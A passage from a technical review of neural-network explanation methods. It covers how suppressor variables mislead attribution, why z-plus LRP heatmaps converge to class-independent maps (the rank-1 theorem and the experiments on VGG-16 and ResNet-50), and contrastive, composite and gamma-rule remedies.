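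Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, used a problem simple enough to solve exactly instead of images. It has two features with correlated noise, and only one depends on the class. The best possible classifier is linear. In one case, it gives the other feature, the suppressor, a weight of about 0.9 and the informative feature a weight of about 0.4, so keeping only the feature ranked most important would keep the suppressor.

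Their formulas show that the gradient, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and permutation importance all give the suppressor non-zero importance whenever the noise is correlated. Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change that would reverse a decision, also change the suppressor. The linear pattern, FIRM and two other methods give it exactly zero importance. All four use training data statistics, but that is not enough, since a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations still gives the suppressor non-zero importance. The result of deep Taylor decomposition depends on the root point, and the suppressor's importance is zero when the distractor is used as the root point.

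Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, list LRP among the methods that fail, arguing that its scores reduce to the weights in a linear model. LRP-0 actually gives the weights times the inputs, but this still assigns relevance to any suppressor with a nonzero value.

The 2023 analysis also found that pixel flipping, a form of the occlusion test, gives importance to suppressors, because removing a suppressor makes predictions worse. Such a test cannot show that a method is right to ignore distractors, so PatternAttribution's success on VGG-16 is weaker evidence for the theory behind it.

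It is less clear how far the correction works beyond linear models. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) compared sixteen methods, including LRP, on 64 × 64-pixel images containing T-shaped and L-shaped blocks. Smoothing the background noise, which turns background pixels into suppressors, made most explanations worse. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear task but less well on most of the others, particularly when the shapes moved and rotated. They did best on the task where both shapes always appeared in fixed positions. When the shapes moved on a smoothed background, a simple edge detector, which does not use the network at all, outperformed nearly every method.

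In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) apply the correction to a linear approximation of the model around each input. Their method did better than the other explanation methods on the non-linear tasks, but it was no better than edge detection on moving shapes with a smoothed background. The method also needs training images that line up with one another, such as brain scans rather than ordinary photographs.

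### Faithful to the model or informative about the data

The microphone model does use x2, since setting x2 to zero raises the output from 1 to 4. Setting x1 to zero lowers it from 1 to −3. LRP-0 is perfectly faithful here by the standard of the occlusion test, because its relevances of −3 for x2 and 4 for x1 are exactly the amounts each input adds to the output. PatternAttribution's correction fails the same test because it gives x2 a value of zero, which wrongly implies that removing x2 would change nothing.

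Haufe and colleagues question what it means for a model to "use" a feature in such a case. If the traffic gets louder, both microphones pick it up and the output stays the same, so x2 on its own carries no information about the output. Changing x2 while holding x1 fixed breaks the relationship between the inputs that the model relies on. This is a good reason not to read x2's relevance as evidence about the speaker. But the relationship can break in practice. If the second microphone fails and records zero, the output jumps to 4, and an engineer looking for the fault needs to know that the model depends on x2.

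The correction can also change when the model does not. If the traffic tends to be louder when the speaker is, with a correlation of 0.5, the second input carries some information about the speaker. PatternAttribution then gives relevances of 1.5 and −0.5 instead of 1 and 0. LRP-0 still gives 4 and −3 for the same inputs, because the model still computes x1 − x2. PatternAttribution therefore describes the model together with its data.

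Researchers faced the same choice with Shapley values, which SHAP approximates. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right version depends on the purpose. Loan applicants want to know why the model rejected them, so their explanation should be true to the model, while biologists looking for genes related to a disease need one that is true to the data. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), explanations that are true to the model can show whether it depends on weight or on body mass index, which helps with debugging, while explanations that are true to the data spread credit across correlated features.

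Developers and auditors usually want the first kind of explanation, which LRP-0 provides for a linear model. Doctors and scientists usually want the second, because they read a bright region in a scan as a sign of disease. Wilming and colleagues believe that most people read heatmaps this way, though they did not test this on users. The objection rules out this reading of LRP-0 heatmaps, but it does not show that LRP-0 misdescribes a linear model.

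Even an auditor may need both model-based and data-based methods. Haufe and colleagues consider a hiring model that gives weight to an applicant's sex. The model may be using sex to predict performance at work or removing the influence of sex from another feature, and relevance on sex is compatible with either. Wilming and colleagues suggested in 2021 that users could keep only the features that both a model-based and a data-based method mark. In the microphone example, this would keep only x1, which is right for someone looking for the speaker but hides the model's dependence on the second microphone.

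## Why z-plus heatmaps barely depend on the class (2018–2020)

Suppressor variables limit what users can learn about the data from a heatmap, even when the model is linear. The z-plus rule limits what they can learn about the network itself, because its heatmaps for deep networks look almost the same whichever class the user asks about. This separate problem gets worse with depth. LRP's developers had presented the method as class-specific, and z-plus was their default rule for hidden layers.

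An early sign came from research on locating objects in photographs. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced a method that shares relevance exactly as z-plus does. When they gave GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier, a picture of an elephant and a zebra, the heatmap for "elephant" did not suppress the zebra.

They also checked whether the brightest point of a heatmap lay on the object it was supposed to explain. In the harder images of one collection, the target was small and at least one other kind of object was present. On these images, GoogLeNet's z-plus heatmaps hit the target in 60.4% of cases, slightly less often than plain gradient heatmaps (61.4%). Always pointing at the centre of the image scored 42.6%. Subtracting a heatmap for "not this class" raised the z-plus score to 72.3%, so the network held class information that the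 ordinary heatmap did not show.

The result was different for photographs dominated by a single object. Zhang and colleagues drew boxes around the bright regions of the heatmaps and compared them with the true outlines. The z-plus boxes were wrong in 38.7% of images, compared with 41.6% for the gradient and 57.0% for the subtracted heatmaps. Z-plus highlights whatever object is present, so it does well when there is only one.

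In their 2017 tutorial, LRP developers Montavon and colleagues reported the related problem that LRP spreads relevance over too many neurons in fully connected layers, where every neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer below. They advised readers to use networks with few such layers, but did not link the problem to the choice of class.

In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) applied z-plus to three standard photograph classifiers, AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, with a related rule for the pixel layer. For each image they drew one heatmap for each of the three most probable classes, and a fourth for ten classes picked at random from the top hundred. They judged the heatmaps by eye and found them almost identical, even for the random classes.

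Gu and colleagues attributed this to the pattern of active neurons. For a given image, the same ReLUs are active and each max-pooling layer selects the same neurons, so the same neurons receive relevance whichever class the user chooses. This explanation is incomplete, because the active neurons determine which inputs can receive relevance but not how much each one gets. In the small network from the first section, LRP-0 gave the inputs relevances of 3 and 2 for one class and 3 and −5 for another, even though the same two hidden neurons were active.

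### A random walk down the network

Zhang and colleagues describe their rule as a random walk. A walker starts at the output neuron for a class such as "elephant" and moves down one layer at a time, choosing each next neuron with probability proportional to its positive contribution. A neuron's relevance is the probability that the walker passes through it. Multiplying these probabilities by the class score makes the heatmap add up to that score.

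The probabilities for one layer form a matrix Z. Its entry in row i and column j is the share of relevance that the upper neuron j passes to the lower neuron i:

Z_ij = z_ij⁺ / Σ_k z_kj⁺

No entry is negative, and each column adds up to 1 because the rule conserves relevance. Multiplying the relevances of the upper layer by Z gives those of the lower layer. For a network with n layers, the heatmap is therefore

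R = Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_n · v

Here Z_1 belongs to the layer nearest the input, and v has the score of the explained class in one position and zeros everywhere else. The matrices depend on the weights and the image, and the choice of class affects only v.

The end point of a random walk of this kind tends to depend little on its starting point. If one walk starts at "cat" and another at "dog", and both reach the same neuron, their chances of reaching any particular pixel are the same from then on. The more layers the walks pass through, the more likely they are to have met, and the less the heatmap depends on the class.

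### The rank-1 theorem

Leon Sixt, Maximilian Granz and Tim Landgraf of Freie Universität Berlin made this precise in 2020 with a theorem about infinite sequences of non-negative matrices A_1, A_2, A_3, … that approach a limit. If the limit has no column of zeros and no two orthogonal columns, the product A_1·A_2·A_3·… converges to a matrix of rank 1, which sends every vector to a multiple of one fixed vector.

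A rank-1 matrix has the form c·γᵀ, where c and γ are vectors. Applying it to v gives

(c·γᵀ)·v = c·(γᵀ·v)

The part in brackets on the right is a single number. Once the lower layers have converged to such a matrix, the layers above can only scale the whole heatmap by this number. With z-plus, the number is the total relevance, because every column of the product still adds up to 1. The heatmaps for "dog" and "cat" then differ only in scale, which is set by each class's score. Software usually removes this difference by rescaling heatmaps before displaying them.

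The proof is geometric. In two dimensions, a vector without negative entries points between the two axes. A non-negative matrix turns any such vector into a mixture of the matrix's columns, so the result lies in the cone between them. Multiplying on the right by another non-negative matrix produces new columns that are mixtures of the old ones, so the new cone lies inside the old one. Under the conditions of the theorem, the cone narrows to a single direction as more matrices are added.

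Z_1 sets the first and widest cone, and each later layer can only narrow the range of directions within it. The layers nearest the input therefore have the most influence on the heatmap, and the last layer, where the network separates the classes, has the least.

One excluded case is a column of zeros, which belongs to a neuron that passes no relevance down. Another is a pair of orthogonal columns. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal when they have no non-zero position in common, so the two upper neurons send relevance to entirely different neurons below, and walkers on them cannot meet in the next layer. This happens in the small network from the first section, where z-plus sends all the relevance of h1 to x1 and all the relevance of h2 to x2. Its z-plus heatmaps can therefore differ as much as the relevances of h1 and h2 do.

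*Projective convergence of columns for inhomogeneous products of matrices with nonnegative entries* (2009) proves that, under a technical condition, rescaled products of non-negative matrices can approach only matrices of rank 1. *Normalized image of a vector by an infinite product of nonnegative matrices* (2022) notes that if the matrices are strictly positive and drawn from a finite set, the rescaled image of every non-zero, non-negative vector converges. Matrices from z-plus are rarely strictly positive, because every negative weight produces a zero, so the weaker conditions of the 2009 theorem are important here.

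### Two classes after five layers

A small example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose every layer has two neurons and passes relevance down with the same matrix:

Z = [[0.7, 0.4], [0.3, 0.6]]

The first upper neuron sends 70% of its relevance to the first lower neuron and 30% to the second. The second upper neuron sends 40% to the first lower neuron and 60% to the second. An explanation of class A starts with relevance (1, 0) on the upper neurons, and an explanation of class B starts with (0, 1).

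| Layers passed | Heatmap for class A | Heatmap for class B | Difference | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 90° |
| 1 | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.400, 0.600 | 0.3 | 33° |
| 2 | 0.610, 0.390 | 0.520, 0.480 | 0.09 | 10° |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 | 0.027 | 3° |
| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 | 0.00243 | 0.3° |

The difference between the two heatmaps is the share of relevance that would have to move to turn one into the other. It starts at 1, because the heatmaps don't overlap, and each layer multiplies it by 0.3. After five layers it is about 0.002, which is too small to see. Both heatmaps approach (4/7, 3/7), or about (0.571, 0.429).

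The factor of 0.3 comes from the overlap between the two columns. Both upper neurons send at least 40% of their relevance to the first lower neuron and at least 30% to the second, so 70% of their relevance goes to the same places. Two walkers on different neurons can therefore meet with probability 0.7 at each step, and the chance that they have not met after five steps is 0.3⁵, or 0.00243. If the columns were orthogonal, the overlap would be zero and the difference would not shrink.

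Negative entries remove this guarantee. Consider the matrix

[[1.5, −1], [−0.5, 2]]

Its columns also add up to 1, so it conserves relevance. It turns (1, 0) into (1.5, −0.5) and (0, 1) into (−1, 2). The difference between the two classes therefore grows from (1, −1) to (2.5, −2.5), a factor of 2.5 in a single layer. This shows that conservation alone does not make the heatmaps similar, although one layer is not enough to tell what a long product of such matrices will do. The shrinking in the first example depends on the absence of negative entries.

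### Real networks have finitely many layers

The theorem concerns the limit of infinitely many layers, so it does not by itself prove that any real network's heatmap is independent of the class. How much it matters in practice depends on how fast the matrix product converges. Sixt and colleagues simulated finite products and found that products of non-negative matrices converge exponentially fast, as in the example above.

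Dense (fully connected) layers quickly make the relevance for different classes similar because their neurons draw on the same inputs. If an idealized layer has 4,096 equally active neurons, with weights of equal size and random sign, two neurons in the layer above share about half of their positive inputs. One layer therefore cuts the difference between two classes from 1 to about 0.5. In the next such layer, each heatmap averages over some 2,000 neurons, and the difference falls to about 0.01. Trained weights are not random, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests why Montavon and colleagues saw LRP lose selectivity in these layers. VGG-16 ends with three dense layers, and the relevance must pass through all of them before it reaches the layers that preserve positions in the image.

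Convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position, mix relevance less thoroughly. A 1×1 filter combines only the features at a single position, so relevance never moves between positions. The columns for different positions are therefore orthogonal, and the theorem does not apply to the layer as a whole. Sixt and colleagues conclude that convergence is only local in this case. Information about which features the relevance came from may be lost at each position, but the amounts of relevance at different positions can still depend on the class.

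With 3×3 filters, the receptive fields of neighbouring neurons overlap, so relevance can spread sideways, but only by one position per layer. Two neurons ten positions apart share no inputs until the relevance has passed through at least five layers, unless pooling brings them closer. Convergence across the whole image is therefore slower than in dense layers. The theorem doesn't specify how far the heatmaps of a particular network have converged, so this has to be measured.

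### Experiments on three networks

Sixt and colleagues measured this on three networks, using 200 images. The smallest network had four convolutional and two dense layers and classified small photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes. The other two were trained on ImageNet: VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with skip connections. They compared several versions of LRP, DeepLIFT, PatternAttribution and other methods that modify the backward pass, such as guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU.

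One illustration uses VGG-16 and a picture of a cat and a dog. The z-plus heatmaps for "cat" and "dog" look the same, so the "cat" heatmap is not evidence that the network used the dog to recognize a cat, though a user who saw only that heatmap might conclude that it did.

The random-logit test repeats this comparison systematically, using heatmaps for the correct class and a randomly chosen one. Sixt and colleagues measured the similarity of the two heatmaps with a standard index on which identical images score 1. The methods that their analysis identified as converging scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

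Two noisy heatmaps would also differ, so the lower scores do not show that the other methods are right. A score near 1 is more informative, although Arras and colleagues' point that some resemblance is expected also applies here.

Sixt and colleagues also ran the parameter randomization test, which replaces trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down. The methods fell into the same two groups. Heatmaps from the converging methods stayed similar even after the randomization had reached the convolutional layers, while the others changed. LRP's developers later disputed whether this test is fair.

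Their third measurement, cosine similarity convergence, avoids both disputes because it doesn't change the weights or use classes. The experimenter picks a layer, replaces the relevance there with random numbers, and propagates these down to the input in the usual way. The experimenter then repeats this with different random numbers and computes the cosine of the angle between the two results at each layer on the way down. The cosine is 1 if the results point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

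Two independent random vectors in a wide layer are almost at right angles. If they still produce the same heatmap, the layers in between have removed the differences between them, and would also remove the differences between classes. In the two-neuron example, the cosine similarity between the two classes' heatmaps rises from 0 at the start to 0.84 after one layer, 0.98 after two and 0.999 after three.

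The cosine rose to at least 0.99 for every method except LRP-0, DeepLIFT and, on VGG-16, one unusual setting of the alpha-beta rule. Even the small CIFAR-10 network was deep enough for z-plus to converge. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, so the heatmaps need not be identical. Subtracting one heatmap from another can amplify the remaining difference, which would explain the gain that Zhang and colleagues obtained.

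Of the three measurements, cosine similarity convergence supports the theory most directly, because it shows that the rule would make the heatmaps alike even if the relevance in the upper layers were entirely different. The random-logit test shows that the heatmaps are alike, but not whether the network or the rule causes the similarity.

### Which rules escape

The theorem covers z-plus and deep Taylor decomposition, whose separate rule for pixels also produces no negative shares. It does not apply to other rules, whose matrices can have negative entries.

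LRP-0 did not converge. In a ReLU network without biases, it equals gradient times input, and the gradient's backward pass uses both positive and negative weights. So keeping negative contributions makes LRP-0 heatmaps noisy but also lets them respond to the class.

The alpha-beta rule restores some negative relevance when β is above zero. LRP's developers recommended α = 2 and β = 1 for cases where z-plus heatmaps were too diffuse. Sixt and colleagues found that the rule still converged with this setting, even though the matrix with negative entries in the example preserved the class. Even with α = 5 and β = 4, convergence was considerable on ResNet-50, though weaker on VGG-16. Allowing negative entries is therefore not enough to keep the heatmap dependent on the later layers.

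Of the methods with modified backward rules, only DeepLIFT and LRP-0 did not converge. DeepLIFT separates positive and negative changes from the reference input, but negative weights can turn either into the other. If a neuron has a negative weight, a rise in its output lowers the sum in the neuron above, so negative relevance in the upper layer becomes positive in the lower one.

Sixt and colleagues tested whether this exchange was responsible by removing it from DeepLIFT. Positive relevance then came only from positive relevance in the layer above, and negative relevance only from negative. Each kind passed through a chain of non-negative matrices, and the altered DeepLIFT converged. This is the best evidence for their explanation because the test changed the suspected cause and left most of the method as it was.

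| Method | Does the theorem apply? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| z-plus (LRP-α1β0) | Yes | Converges |
| LRP-α2β1 | No | Converges |
| LRP-α5β4 | No | Converges on ResNet-50, less on VGG-16 |
| LRP-0 | No | Does not converge |
| DeepLIFT | No | Does not converge |
| DeepLIFT with positive and negative relevance separated | Yes | Converges |

The table also shows a gap in the theory, which explains why z-plus converges but not why α2β1 does. The theory has the same problem with guided backpropagation, which converges even though it uses negative weights.

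### A rival explanation

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) argue in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* that z-plus, guided backpropagation and similar methods all produce heatmaps that resemble the input image, and that this resemblance makes the heatmaps insensitive to the upper layers.

A ReLU neuron is active only if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive, so the weight vector of every active neuron points at least partly in the direction of the input. If the backward pass adds up these vectors with positive coefficients, their sum also leans towards the input. The ordinary gradient gives some of the vectors negative coefficients, so those terms point away from the input. Zheng and colleagues prove that in a single layer with very many randomly weighted neurons, a sum with positive coefficients approximates the input itself. According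 to a second theorem, which covers several layers under idealized conditions, relevance that already resembles a hidden layer's activations produces a heatmap closer to the input than unrelated relevance would.

One experiment on VGG-16 replaced the gradient's backward rule with z-plus in more and more layers, starting from the top. The cosine similarity between the heatmap and the image rose as more layers were replaced. It was also higher in a network with random weights than in the trained one. The trained network's heatmaps lost background details such as leaves but kept the edges of the object.

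Zheng and colleagues challenge Sixt and colleagues most directly by damaging the upper layers in different ways. Replacing the weights with random ones hardly changed the heatmaps, but setting most of the weights to zero, so that a dense layer kept only one input neuron in 400, removed much of their content. Zheng and colleagues read the rank-1 account as implying that no change to the upper layers can affect the heatmap, so they take the second result to refute it.

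That reading is too strong. Removing most of the weights can leave neurons with no inputs or with none in common, and the theorem excludes those cases. A finite network also need not have converged completely. But the experiment does correct a common summary of the 2020 results. Z-plus heatmaps are insensitive to the user's choice of class and to random weights in the upper layers, but they still change when those layers are altered drastically enough.

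The two explanations are largely compatible. The rank-1 theorem implies that the heatmaps for all classes share one direction, and the alignment argument suggests that this direction looks like a filtered version of the image. This would also explain why the heatmaps are convincing. They show recognizable objects because the image contains them and the lower layers respond to their edges, regardless of how the last layer uses that information.

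### Why few people noticed

Researchers had been using these heatmaps for five years by 2020, and Sixt and colleagues offer several reasons why the problem had attracted so little attention. When a heatmap looks wrong, there is usually no correct answer to compare it with, and it is easy to blame the network. Most standard test images also contain a single object. A heatmap that highlights this object looks like a good explanation of the correct class, and few users would ask for the heatmap of a class that is not in the picture. The results of Zhang and colleagues fit this account, since z-plus did best on images with one dominant object.

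In some applications, losing information from the later layers may do little harm. Sixt and colleagues mention the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, where local features may be enough to recognize the damage. They were referring to a 2019 study from Berlin's Charité hospital by Böhle, Eitel and colleagues, *Layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining deep neural network decisions*. The study used up to three scans each from 193 patients and 151 healthy people. A network trained on scans from most of these people reached 87.96% accuracy on a separate test group.

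Böhle and colleagues chose β = 0, which is the z-plus rule, because they wanted to see all the evidence for Alzheimer's disease, including small damaged areas surrounded by healthy tissue. They hoped the heatmaps would show doctors what suggests Alzheimer's in a particular patient. The heatmaps put much of the relevance in the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus, which the disease is known to damage. Among correctly diagnosed patients, a smaller hippocampus was associated with more relevance there, with a correlation of −0.56. For guided backpropagation, the correlation was 0.10 and not statistically significant.

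All of these heatmaps explain the output for Alzheimer's, even those of healthy people. This allowed patients and healthy people to be compared on one scale, but it also meant that nobody compared the heatmaps for "Alzheimer's" and "healthy" in the same brain. The network had four convolutional and two dense layers, like the CIFAR-10 network on which z-plus converged. If z-plus also converged here, the two heatmaps would have looked nearly identical, and the regions highlighted as evidence for the disease in a patient would have been highlighted equally as evidence for health.

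Some of the reported findings would still hold despite this. The heatmaps varied widely between patients. In one patient the relevance lay mainly in the temporal lobe, and in another the frontal areas were more prominent. The rank-1 theorem allows for such variation because the matrices change with the scan. The link with hippocampal size could also be real, since the lower layers can detect local shrinkage on their own.

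The total relevance in a z-plus heatmap must follow the network's score for Alzheimer's, because the rule conserves that score. The score was typically below 0.5 for healthy people, so they would have less relevance than patients even if the rule distributed it badly within each brain. Böhle and colleagues' finding that healthy people had much less relevance than patients is therefore weaker evidence for LRP than it appears, although they took it as a strength of the method because guided backpropagation hardly separated the two groups. The same applies to the healthy people whom the network misdiagnosed, whose heatmaps showed less relevance than those of real patients but in similar areas.

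Böhle and colleagues warned that heatmaps lack a ground truth and cannot show how brain regions interact. In their example, a pattern in the hippocampus counts as evidence only if the network also finds a certain structure elsewhere. A network would probably combine such distant clues in its later layers, and a converged z-plus heatmap would look the same however the network combined them.

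## New rules meant to restore class sensitivity (2018–2026)

The researchers who first noticed that z-plus heatmaps barely depend on the class also proposed fixes. Zhang and colleagues, and later Gu and colleagues, subtracted a heatmap for the other classes. LRP's developers instead combined several rules within one network, and in 2019 they added the gamma rule, which lets users decide how strongly to favour positive contributions. These remedies can all make the heatmaps for two classes look more different, but Sixt and colleagues tested the subtractions and the combined rules and found that relevance still converges in the layers below.

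### Subtracting the other classes

Gu and colleagues call their method contrastive LRP. It computes a z-plus heatmap R for one class, say "zebra", and another heatmap, R_dual, for an artificial opposite, "non-zebra". It then keeps whatever the zebra heatmap has in excess:

R_CLRP = max(0, R − R_dual)

R_dual, the relevance map for the opposite of "zebra", can be built in two ways. One spreads the zebra score evenly over all the other classes before passing it down. The other reverses the sign of every weight entering the zebra neuron, so that features that counted against "zebra" receive the relevance. Because the z-plus rule conserves relevance, R and R_dual each sum to the same score and need no rescaling before R_dual is subtracted from R.

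Contrastive excitation backpropagation, which Zhang and colleagues had introduced in 2016, subtracts in the last layer instead. The relevance that reaches the last hidden layer is

R = (Z⁺ − N⁺)·m

Here m has a 1 for the explained class and zeros elsewhere, Z⁺ is the z-plus matrix of the last layer, and N⁺ is the same matrix computed with the sign of every weight reversed. For a given image, every lower layer multiplies the relevance by a fixed matrix, so subtracting before or after the remaining layers gives the same result. Apart from its scale and the removal of negative values, this is Gu and colleagues' version with reversed weights.

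The two-neuron example from the previous section shows why subtraction can work. After five layers, the heatmaps were (0.572, 0.428) for class A and (0.570, 0.430) for class B. Subtracting B from A and setting the negative value to zero leaves 0.00243 on the first input and nothing on the second. Subtracting A from B does the reverse. After the software rescales the results for display, one heatmap highlights only the first input and the other only the second, although the original heatmaps were nearly identical.

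Gu and colleagues found that, in photographs of zebras and elephants together, VGG-16's ordinary LRP heatmaps marked both animals for either class, while the contrastive heatmaps marked only the animal whose class was being explained. They also made heatmaps for eight individual neurons in the network's first dense layer, using a picture of a toyshop. Ordinary LRP gave almost the same heatmap for all eight. The contrastive heatmaps marked a toy lion for one neuron and a gorilla for another, and covering a neuron's marked patch often lowered its output more than covering the other marked patches did.

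They then ran an ablation test on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In each image, they replaced a 9 × 9 patch at the heatmap's brightest point with average pixel values and measured how far the output for the correct class fell.

| Method | Fall on AlexNet | Fall on VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| LRP (z-plus) | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
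| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

Contrastive LRP outperformed LRP clearly in AlexNet but only slightly in VGG-16, where guided backpropagation did best. Guided backpropagation is insensitive to the class, so a test on which it can do best does not measure class sensitivity. The pictures with two animals are more relevant to class sensitivity, though Gu and colleagues judged them by eye. They report that contrastive heatmaps for images with several objects always differed between classes but did not always make sense, and that similar classes still had similar heatmaps.

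Sixt and colleagues object that the subtraction does not change the convergence in the lower layers. Their theorem implies the stronger point that R and R_dual, which have equal totals, would be identical after full convergence, leaving the contrastive heatmap blank. Everything the heatmap shows in a real network therefore comes from incomplete convergence.

Sixt and colleagues scaled VGG-16's z-plus heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" to run from 0 to 1 and found a total absolute difference (L1 norm) of only 0.000371. They add that contrastive excitation backpropagation would become insensitive to the class again in a network with more dense layers. In the two-neuron example, using ten layers instead of five would leave a difference of about 0.000006.

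A small remainder can still be informative, as the zebra and elephant example suggests, but rescaling makes a remainder that is a tenth of the relevance look the same as one that is a millionth. Contrastive LRP also does not conserve relevance, so a pixel's brightness no longer represents its share of the class score.

### Different rules for different layers

LRP's developers instead used different rules in different layers. By 2019 they commonly used LRP-0 or the epsilon rule with a small ε in the dense layers near the output, and the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 or 2 in the convolutional layers. In the layer nearest the pixels they often used the flat rule, which divides each neuron's relevance equally among its inputs. Montavon, Binder and colleagues recommended a similar arrangement in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation: An Overview* (2019), with the gamma rule in the lower layers.

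Such a composite is meant to use each rule where its weakness does the least harm. Z-plus loses class sensitivity fastest in dense layers, so those layers use LRP-0 instead. LRP-0 becomes noisy over many layers, so the network's long stack of convolutional layers uses a rule that is less sensitive to shattered gradients.

Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, acknowledged that this practice had spread on "humanly observed evidence alone". They set out to measure its benefit, using photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. They tested CaffeNet on about 10,000 images from Pascal VOC, which often contain several kinds of object, and VGG-16 on the ImageNet validation images, which have one labelled class each.

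Their basic measure, μ, is the share of positive relevance that falls inside the box of the explained class. A high μ is easier to get with a large box, so a weighted version, μ_w, multiplies μ by the image's area divided by the box's area. Spreading relevance evenly over the image gives a μ_w of 1.

| Rule | CaffeNet, μ_w | CaffeNet, μ | VGG-16, μ_w | VGG-16, μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite with α = 2 and the flat rule | 2.716 | 0.532 | 1.902 | 0.714 |
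| Composite with α = 1 | 2.664 | 0.539 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| LRP-0 throughout | 2.128 | 0.480 | 1.347 | 0.632 |
| z-plus throughout | 1.486 | 0.403 | 1.609 | 0.699 |
| Even spread | 1.000 | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.547 |

On Pascal VOC, the composite rules did best by a wide margin. With α = 1, the composite put 54% of the positive relevance inside the box, compared with 40% for z-plus, which tended to mark every object in the picture. On ImageNet, the same composite beat z-plus on the weighted measure but scored slightly lower on the unweighted one (69.0% against 69.9%). Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that composites clearly and consistently outperform the other methods, which is too strong for VGG-16 unless one counts only the weighted measure or the best composite. The composites' larger advantage on Pascal VOC makes sense because the choice of class matters more when a picture contains several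 classes.

The measure rests on the assumption that the networks recognize objects from the objects themselves rather than from the background. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested this by covering either the object or everything else with the average colour, and the class score fell further when they covered the object. This supports the assumption on average, but it does not establish that all the relevance belongs inside the box. If a network really used the background, a rule that moved relevance from there to the object would score better.

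### Bright patches with a fixed pattern

Sixt and colleagues repeated the parameter randomization test with the composite rules, using α = 1 and α = 2. On VGG-16, randomizing the weights now changed the heatmaps, but it appeared to brighten some areas and darken others while leaving the detail within each area the same.

Cosine measurements showed that random relevance vectors stayed distinct while LRP-0 propagated them through the dense layers, but began to align as soon as the alpha-beta rule was applied. The dense layers can therefore still affect how much relevance each region gets, but they have little effect on how the lower layers redistribute it.

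For a standard input image, VGG-16's last pooling layer passes 25,088 numbers to the dense layers, 512 features at each position in a 7 × 7 grid. LRP-0 can give each of these numbers a different relevance for "cat" than for "dog". If the convolutional layers then converge at each position, the relevance there only scales a fixed pattern of pixels, so the heatmap depends on just 49 numbers, one for each position.

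For example, an image might have two patches of two pixels each, with a fixed pattern of (0.8, 0.2) in the left patch and (0.3, 0.7) in the right. If explaining "cat" assigns a relevance of 4 to the left patch and 1 to the right, the left pixels get 3.2 and 0.8, and the right pixels get 0.3 and 0.7. If explaining "dog" assigns 1 to the left patch and 4 to the right, the left pixels get 0.8 and 0.2, and the right pixels get 1.2 and 2.8. The two heatmaps highlight different patches, but in both of them the first pixel in the left patch gets four times as much relevance as its neighbour.

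This is an idealization, since the filters overlap and convergence is never complete, but it helps explain what a composite heatmap can and cannot show. Forty-nine numbers are plenty to distinguish a cat on the left from a dog on the right, but they cannot show whether the network recognized the cat by its ears or its whiskers if both lie in the same patch, even though every whisker is visible in the heatmap.

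One of Kohlbrenner and colleagues' illustrations gives similar evidence. They applied the flat rule, which ignores what a layer has learned, to all of VGG-16's convolutional and pooling layers, and the blurred heatmaps still separated a tiger cat from a Bernese mountain dog. The class information had come through the dense layers and still roughly indicated the relevant regions of the image. Their box measure could hardly have detected the problem that Sixt and colleagues describe, because most boxes are larger than one patch.

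On ResNet-50, even the coarse map largely failed. This network has a single dense layer, which follows global average pooling, where each feature is averaged over the whole 7 × 7 grid. In the backward pass, the pooling step gives every position the same gradient vector, so the class alone does not favor any location. The last convolutional layers work on the same 7 × 7 grid, and three layers of 3 × 3 filters are enough to spread relevance from the central position to all 49. On a grid this small, convolutions mix relevance almost as thoroughly as dense layers do, and Sixt and colleagues found that the heatmaps still converged across the whole image.

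Composite rules only partly restore class sensitivity, and how much they restore depends on the architecture. They help most in networks like VGG-16 and CaffeNet, which end in several dense layers, and least in networks with global average pooling.

### The gamma rule

The gamma rule replaces the choice between LRP-0 and z-plus with a dial. In the notation used so far,

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij + γ·z_ij⁺) / (Σ_k (z_kj + γ·z_kj⁺)) · R_j

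This rule is the same as LRP-0 when γ = 0, and it counts positive contributions double when γ = 1. As γ approaches infinity, the rule becomes z-plus, in which negative contributions have no effect.

In the small network from the first section, neuron h1 has relevance 2 and received contributions of 2 from x1 and −1 from x2. Setting γ = 1 doubles the positive contribution to 4, so the sum becomes 3, and h1 passes relevance of 2.67 to x1 and −0.67 to x2. Neuron h2 has relevance 3 and received −1 from x1 and 4 from x2. The 4 doubles to 8, so the sum becomes 7, and h2 passes −0.43 to x1 and 3.43 to x2. The total relevance is about 2.24 for x1 and 2.76 for x2.

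The last two columns of the table show the trade-off that the parameter controls. "Amplification" is the total absolute relevance that h1 passes down for each unit it receives. Any excess over 1 consists of positive and negative amounts that cancel, which makes LRP-0 heatmaps noisy in deep networks. "Class difference" is the factor by which this layer multiplies the difference between the heatmaps of two classes, one that depends only on h1 and one that depends only on h2.

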